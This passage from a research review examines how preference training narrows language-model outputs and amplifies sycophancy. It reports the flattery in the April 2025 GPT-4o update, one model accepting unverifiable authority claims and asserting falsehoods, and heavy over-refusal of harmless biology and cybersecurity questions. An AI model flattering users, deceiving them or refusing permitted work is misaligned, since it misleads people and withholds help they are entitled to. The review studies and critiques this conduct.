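collision probability = Σ p(answer)²

The inverse of the collision probability, which is the chance that two independently drawn answers match, is another effective number of answers. If people split evenly between two options, the collision probability is 0.5 and the effective number is 2. If a model picks one of those options 90% of the time, its collision probability is 0.82 and its effective number is 1.2. The model's collision probability is then 1.64 times the human one, and a ratio above 1 means that the model is too narrow.

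The researchers gave four small instruction-tuned models questions from three large opinion surveys and a description of the respondent's demographic group. For three of the models, the median ratio of human to model effective answers was between 1.6 and 2.9, so they gave about one-third to two-thirds as many effective answers as real members of the group. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, came close to the human level.

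On programming problems, the two Gemma models' programs were less varied in structure than people's, and the two Qwen models' programs were more varied, with median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. The human programs had all passed the tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may come from programs that don't work.

Fine-tuning on human answers moved all four models towards the human level from whichever side they started. In the surveys, every median ratio was within 10% of 1 after about 3,000 examples. Small amounts of data sometimes made things worse, and Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey first rose to 2.22. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that

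|model's collision probability − people's collision probability| ≤ √D_KL(people ‖ model)

so a model with a divergence of 0.01 from the human distribution can't differ from it by more than 0.1 on this measure. Supervised fine-tuning on enough human data therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. Olmo 3 was learning from the answers of other models, which may already have been narrow.

A model can match people's level of variety without matching their opinions. If 70% of people answer yes to a yes-or-no question and 70% of a model's answers are no, the two have the same collision probability. The study also did not track models through preference training, so it can't show whether that stage caused the lack or excess of variety.

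### Tree search

The dialogue experiment with PPO-MCTS, which searches ahead before choosing each token, did not measure diversity. Liu and colleagues explain that their evaluation did not need varied responses, so the search always chose the most-visited token. Repeating a question would normally have produced an identical reply.

The researchers measured diversity on two simpler tasks in which GPT-2 Large continued a short text, and they drew 25 samples for each prompt. Distinct-2 fell from 0.82 with the PPO policy to 0.79 with the search when the goal was a positive tone, and stayed at 0.83 when the goal was to avoid toxic language. The loss was small partly because the researchers chose settings to keep diversity close to the policy's.

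Two temperatures control response diversity in the search. The *search temperature* flattens the policy's probabilities inside the tree, so the search explores less likely tokens. The *choice temperature* flattens the visit counts that the algorithm uses to pick a token. The table gives results for positive tone.

| Simulations per token | Search temperature | Choice temperature | Positive | Distinct-2 | Perplexity |
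|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.59 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 0.66 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 0.64 | 2.68 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 79% | 0.71 | 2.85 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 64% | 0.04 | 2.22 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 87% | 0.79 | 3.42 |
| 50, untried tokens start at zero | 2 | 2 | 79% | 0.36 | 2.47 |

Raising the choice temperature increased variety but modestly reduced success. Raising the search temperature increased both variety and success, because the search found good continuations to which the policy assigned low probability, but it also made the text less fluent.

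The score of 0.04 is 1/25, which is what 25 identical copies of a text without repeated phrases would give. With one simulation and one branch, the algorithm has only one token to choose from, so no temperature can produce variety. Distinct-2 rose to 0.41 with two simulations, 0.63 with five and 0.75 with 20. The researchers always increased the number of branches along with the simulations, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

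Starting the value of untried tokens at zero reduced distinct-2 from 0.79 to 0.36. Making the search favour rarely tried tokens four times as strongly raised it back to 0.77 but lowered success.

Two other results suggest that distinct-n misses much of what changed. Distinct-2 was 0.82 both before PPO and after the longest run, although the texts had become much more alike in tone, with the share of positive continuations rising from 23% to 86%. Choosing the best of 50 samples with the reward model also made the texts more positive and left distinct-2 at 0.82. Sampling tokens by their value scores without a tree produced the highest distinct-2, 0.89, and also the least fluent text.

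### Can decoding restore lost variety?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't restore the lost diversity through changes at inference time alone. Their experiments don't establish this, because the only change they tried to the decoding of the trained models was making Think answer without first writing out its reasoning. They varied the temperature only for the pretrained model.

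Even this one change sometimes increased variety. Karouzos and colleagues report no meaningful increase apart from small gains on two tasks, but their detailed results for summaries contradict this. The last two columns give the share of comparisons in which a judging model preferred Think's summary to a reference summary.

| Texts summarised | Distance with reasoning | Distance without | Wins with reasoning | Wins without |
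|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| BBC articles (XSum) | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The distance between summaries roughly doubled, and for Reddit posts it came close to the pretrained model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the added variety probably came from mistakes. The trade-off was better on creative writing, where the distance rose from 0.199 to 0.245, recovering about an eighth of the loss, and the win rate against the pretrained model fell only from 97% to 93%. On GSM8K, dropping the reasoning made almost no difference to variety.

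Slocum and colleagues show that raising the temperature makes a DPO-trained model's responses more varied but quickly damages them. When they asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative, the model kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, the names and plots varied more, but one story broke down into invented words and fragments of computer code.

Raising the sampling temperature can make answers nonsensical because there are so many possible tokens. Suppose that at every step one sensible token has a probability of 99.9%, and 10,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1%. A temperature of 1.4 raises each probability to the power 1/1.4 and rescales the results, which increases the nonsensical tokens' combined share to about 9%. A 50-token answer would then be free of nonsensical tokens less than 1% of the time, compared with 95% at a temperature of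 1.

Developers can limit the damage by excluding unlikely tokens before sampling. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and *min-p* removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Neither method adjusts for how much a particular choice matters. Several words may be equally good at the start of a story, but only one number may be right in a calculation.

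Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, apply a high temperature only where it seems safe. They define the risk at a given position as

risk = accuracy if the model takes its likeliest token − average accuracy if it samples one

and let the model finish each answer with its likeliest tokens. In one of their examples, the model had to fill in the price of some football boots. Writing 20 led to the correct total of 115, while writing 30 led to 105. If sampling picked a fatal number 40% of the time at such a position, the risk would be 0.4.

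Measuring the risk this way for every token would take far too much computation, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict it from the language model's internal state. When the predicted risk is high, the decoder takes the most likely token. Otherwise, it samples. They tested the method on three sets of mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 25 samples per problem. The method did about as well as min-p at temperatures up to 0.5, and gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p at higher temperatures.

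This variety was again measured by distinct-n among correct answers, so the model may have been rewording one solution. The classifier also learned from problems with known answers. Career advice or a poem has no such answer, and no program can identify the token that made the response bad.

The evidence therefore indicates that decoding can recover some of the variety that training removed, but usually with a growing loss of quality.

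### Training for variety

Slocum and colleagues also tested their split KL penalty, in which α rewards variety and β penalises responses that the reference model finds improbable. In the DPO version, the loss becomes

−log σ(α log[policy(chosen) / policy(rejected)] − β log[reference(chosen) / reference(rejected)])

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary DPO. Raising α above β has nearly the same effect on the ideal policy as sampling at a temperature of α/β, except that the temperature applies to whole responses instead of single tokens. If one complete response is more likely than another, it stays more likely, so a long string of nonsense doesn't become more likely because it has thousands of possible variants at each step.

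The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 test prompts. They compared three measures of quality with three of diversity. Their method offered a better trade-off than ordinary temperature sampling in all nine combinations, and in six it also beat top-k, min-p and a similar method. High values of α lowered quality but did not turn most responses into nonsense.

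Extra variety also helped on the hardest GSM8K mathematics problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, the method beat DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. It matched DPO's result with only 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems, because its most likely solution was usually right and variety only added errors.

A different approach is to include variety in the reward. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, have the policy write eight responses to a prompt, and a classifier decides which of them say essentially the same thing. For each response they calculate

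reward = quality × share of the other responses that differ from it

after rescaling the second factor to between 0 and 1. A good response that nobody else in the group has duplicated keeps its full reward. If it differs from only one of the other seven, it keeps about a seventh. The product assumes that quality scores are positive, since a small multiplier would improve a negative score.

They trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts and compared the method with ordinary group relative policy optimisation. *Different answers* is the average number of responses per prompt that a classifier judged to differ in meaning. The win rate is from AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4o.

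| Model | Training | Win rate | Different answers | Distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Before | 31.9% | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| | Ordinary | 48.7% | 2.08 | 92.8% |
| | With the diversity reward | 55.2% | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| 70 billion parameters | Before | 44.6% | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| | Ordinary | 73.3% | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| | With the diversity reward | 80.4% | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers from the smaller model by three-fifths, but distinct-4, which measures variety of wording, fell by only about one point. In the larger model, distinct-4 rose even though the number of different answers fell. A researcher who measured only wording would therefore have missed the loss of different answers in both models.

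The diversity reward restored the lost answers and improved the win rate. Li and colleagues suggest that the policy found better responses because it explored more during training. When they varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 at test time, the models with the diversity reward combined quality and variety better at both model sizes. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' advice to deal with the problem during training.

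The measured gain in variety probably overstates the true gain somewhat, because the reward and the test use classifiers trained on the same human judgements. A policy can over-optimise a diversity score like any other reward.

One printed example suggests another drawback. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and adds that they don't want to hear the reasoning. Before this training, the 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. Afterwards it recommended Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again. These suggestions were more varied, but each came with a long explanation that the user had asked not to hear.

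## Observations of deployed assistants

Released assistants answer requests that researchers did not plan for, in long conversations, for people who may act on the advice. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. At that scale, a fault that affects one user in 100,000 reaches 5,000 people a week, and a test with a few thousand prompts would probably miss it.

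The causes of such faults are hard to isolate because researchers need versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, and companies rarely release both. Companies also describe their training only in outline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers post-training in one sentence about aligning the model with the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic adds that paid workers help to improve its models through "preference selection", so it still collects human comparisons, but it does not say how many or for which stage of training.

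Users of a deployed assistant interact with more than the trained model. A company can add a *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and *classifiers* (separate models that block some exchanges). The company can change either one without retraining the assistant.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to affirm what a user believes or wants to hear, even when it is wrong. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday, 27 April, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

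The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so it probably added to the sycophancy.

Invented scores illustrate how a new signal can have this effect. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. The primary signal gives honest criticism 1.0 and praise 0.4, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.2 and 1.0. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, criticism has the higher combined score, 0.76 to 0.58. At 50%, praise scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, although each signal still gives the same scores.

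In its first, shorter account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how a reply seemed when the user read it, but the harm from bad advice comes later. OpenAI wrote both accounts, and it called its explanation in the longer one an early assessment. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the change that signal caused.

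OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

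The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings as the new reward. Bai and colleagues' 2022 check with two reward models had a similar weakness.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some versions early.

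### How human feedback amplifies flattery

The GPT-4o episode doesn't explain when training on people's preferences will make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with it. After optimisation with a penalty of strength β, that share changes by

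p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing responses, m₀ is the average among correcting ones, and Z is the average among all responses. Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 0.2 points more than every correction, and β is 0.1. The best policy then agrees 65% of the time. If corrections score 0.2 points more instead, agreement falls to 3%. The result also depends on the starting model. If it agreed 1% of the time, the same reward gap in favour of agreement would raise that to only 7%.

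Weak optimisation increases sycophancy if flattering responses have a higher average reward than corrections. When optimisation is strong, the exponential gives most weight to the highest rewards, so a few flattering responses with very high rewards can increase sycophancy even if corrections have the higher average.

The reward gap comes from people's choices between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias in these choices by averaging the log odds that the agreeing response wins. This can give a different result from counting wins. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins most of the time overall, but the average log odds are slightly negative. A reward model that fits these choices exactly would favour correction on average, because people rejected the agreeing response so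 consistently in the tenth pair.

Raters may favour agreement with a user's mistaken belief because it seems supportive, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, but their paper doesn't test this. ChatGPT users who give thumbs ratings judge replies in their own conversations, as did the workers who made the comparisons in HH-RLHF.

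One study tested whether reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 generated responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it was paired with.

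These results support the proposed mechanism, but they don't measure flattery in any commercial product. The researchers instructed the model to agree or disagree, so its responses may differ from what an assistant would write without those instructions. They also used public reward models rather than OpenAI's, which are secret. The effect can occur without human raters, since Olmo 3 became more sycophantic after DPO on preference pairs that models produced and judged.

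Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with a false belief. Developers would subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward of each agreeing response whenever that quantity is positive. In the example above, it is 0.2, which cancels the gap exactly. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy might learn to agree in ways the detector misses. They prove the result but don't train a model with it.

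Companies now report on sycophancy when they release models. Anthropic found it markedly lower in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, though the company had a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also more willing than recent Claude models to assert falsehoods when instructed to in a system prompt, if the harm seemed low. Both behaviours are excessively deferential, though not flattery in the ordinary sense.

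### Harmless requests refused and harmful ones answered

Developers' own tests from 2026 suggest that needless refusals have become uncommon on most subjects.

| Model | Date | Tested by | Harmless requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Very low refusal rates | Similar to previous models, but worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm |
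| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Anthropic | Among the lowest refusal rates of recent models | High rates of harmless responses |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Anthropic | Rarely refused | Undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI | Fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol | Safer responses than GPT-5.6 Sol |

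Each company compared its models mainly with its own earlier ones, so readers can't use the table to rank Claude against GPT. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that finding no failures in its pre-release alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Independent testers of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, recorded many more refusals in subjects where Anthropic had added classifiers. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ran its set of ten tests, about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also reports that Vals AI, another evaluator, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Both firms test economically useful work, so many of the blocked requests were presumably harmless.

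These results are compatible with Anthropic's low figures, which covered its usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. They are also weak evidence of how training affected the model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but Fable has stricter safeguards, so any difference in what the two refuse comes from the product around the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for its newest pair. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5.1's classifiers would block some harmless cybersecurity work, because the model's greater abilities seemed to call for a wider safety margin.

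System prompts also affect the results. The safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's website, improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests, both single ones and those spread over a conversation. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic changed the system prompt to address most of the problems it had found in conversations about self-harm and in child safety. An auditor who tests a model without that prompt may therefore find more harmful answers than users of the website see.

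The trade-off seen in the laboratory still appears in some products. When Anthropic tested requests related to cyberattacks in Claude Code, its programming tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts, which OpenAI's safe-completion experiments had suggested was possible. Without matched versions of these models, we can't tell whether the training method, the data or greater general ability made the difference.

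### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the studies of sameness described here. The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and used 100 of them to test more than 70 language models, 25 of which they analyse in detail. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at a temperature of 1. They compared responses by embedding similarity, which is 1 minus the embedding distance used earlier to measure diversity.

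In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's answers had an average similarity of 0.81 with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.82 with those of a Qwen model from Alibaba. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a self-help page, but both models came from one company, so this is weaker evidence that separate developers are converging.

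A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that responses paired at random from all the prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but they offer this only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter comparison, pairing responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, length and style.

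Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of the pairs from the same prompt were above 0.8, even with min-p sampling. So the models do repeat themselves, but much of the high similarity comes from answering the same question.

The best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the responses in two dimensions and saw two main groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models. The labels were river for 90% of the responses, thief for 4.5%, and weaving for 3.3%. In their own sample from 15 models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% of responses used a river. The weaver group was therefore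 much smaller than it appeared in the plot, but the models did rely heavily on one metaphor. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

People might choose the river just as often, since the metaphor goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

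### Default views and steerability

A narrow default matters less if users can change it. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat can still serve a vegan well if it adapts once the user mentions being vegan. In experiments from October 2026, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement and measured both the models' defaults and their ability to adapt, which they call *steerability*.

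Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The questions covered six cultural dimensions, and the researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each side of a dimension. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The preference carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training, and to answers in the models' own words.

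Steerability fell more slowly in free writing than in multiple choice. Some models that no longer picked the opposing answer when told to could still argue for it, but further training weakened that ability too. In Llama 3.1, extra training in recognising each view raised steerability from near zero to over 90%. Similar wording in the recognition and steering prompts may account for some of the recovery.

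The researchers also propose letting developers set a target for how often each view appears. At the optimum, a view's share is proportional to

(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1 − a) × (target share)^a

where a, between 0 and 1, is larger when the target has more influence. If ordinary training gives one of two views 98% of responses and the target is an even split, that view keeps 87.5% at a = 0.5 and about 60% at a = 0.9. In two preliminary tests, a practical version of the method moved the mix of views on one dimension closer to its target while another dimension was trained towards a single side.

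### Human feedback and other explanations for sameness

Neither study can show that human-feedback training makes commercial assistants similar. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with each other, so their results combine the effects of every training stage. They suggest shared data or training on text from other models as possible causes. Dierking and colleagues can attribute narrowing to training because they held everything else fixed. But supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF all produced it, and the researchers chose which view the training would favour. They say the experiment isn't meant to describe deployed models, which are trained on many goals at once.

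One finding does fit the laboratory results showing that optimisation magnifies small differences in reward. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores matched people's ratings less well among responses of similar quality. Part of that drop is statistical, because there is little variation to predict when average ratings hardly differ.

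Training on other models' output could explain why assistants from different companies resemble each other. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the Think version of Olmo 3 was trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model, and the fine-tuning data for its Instruct version included answers from three OpenAI models. Supervised fine-tuning on such data can pass on another assistant's habits before preference training begins. If other developers do the same, their models could become similar even if their human raters have quite different tastes.

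Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 commercial models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most language models would choose. Among the responses that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change small enough to be chance, and the researchers didn't establish whether the metaphors were good. A company could put a similar instruction in its system prompt, so the sameness that users notice depends partly on product choices they can't see.
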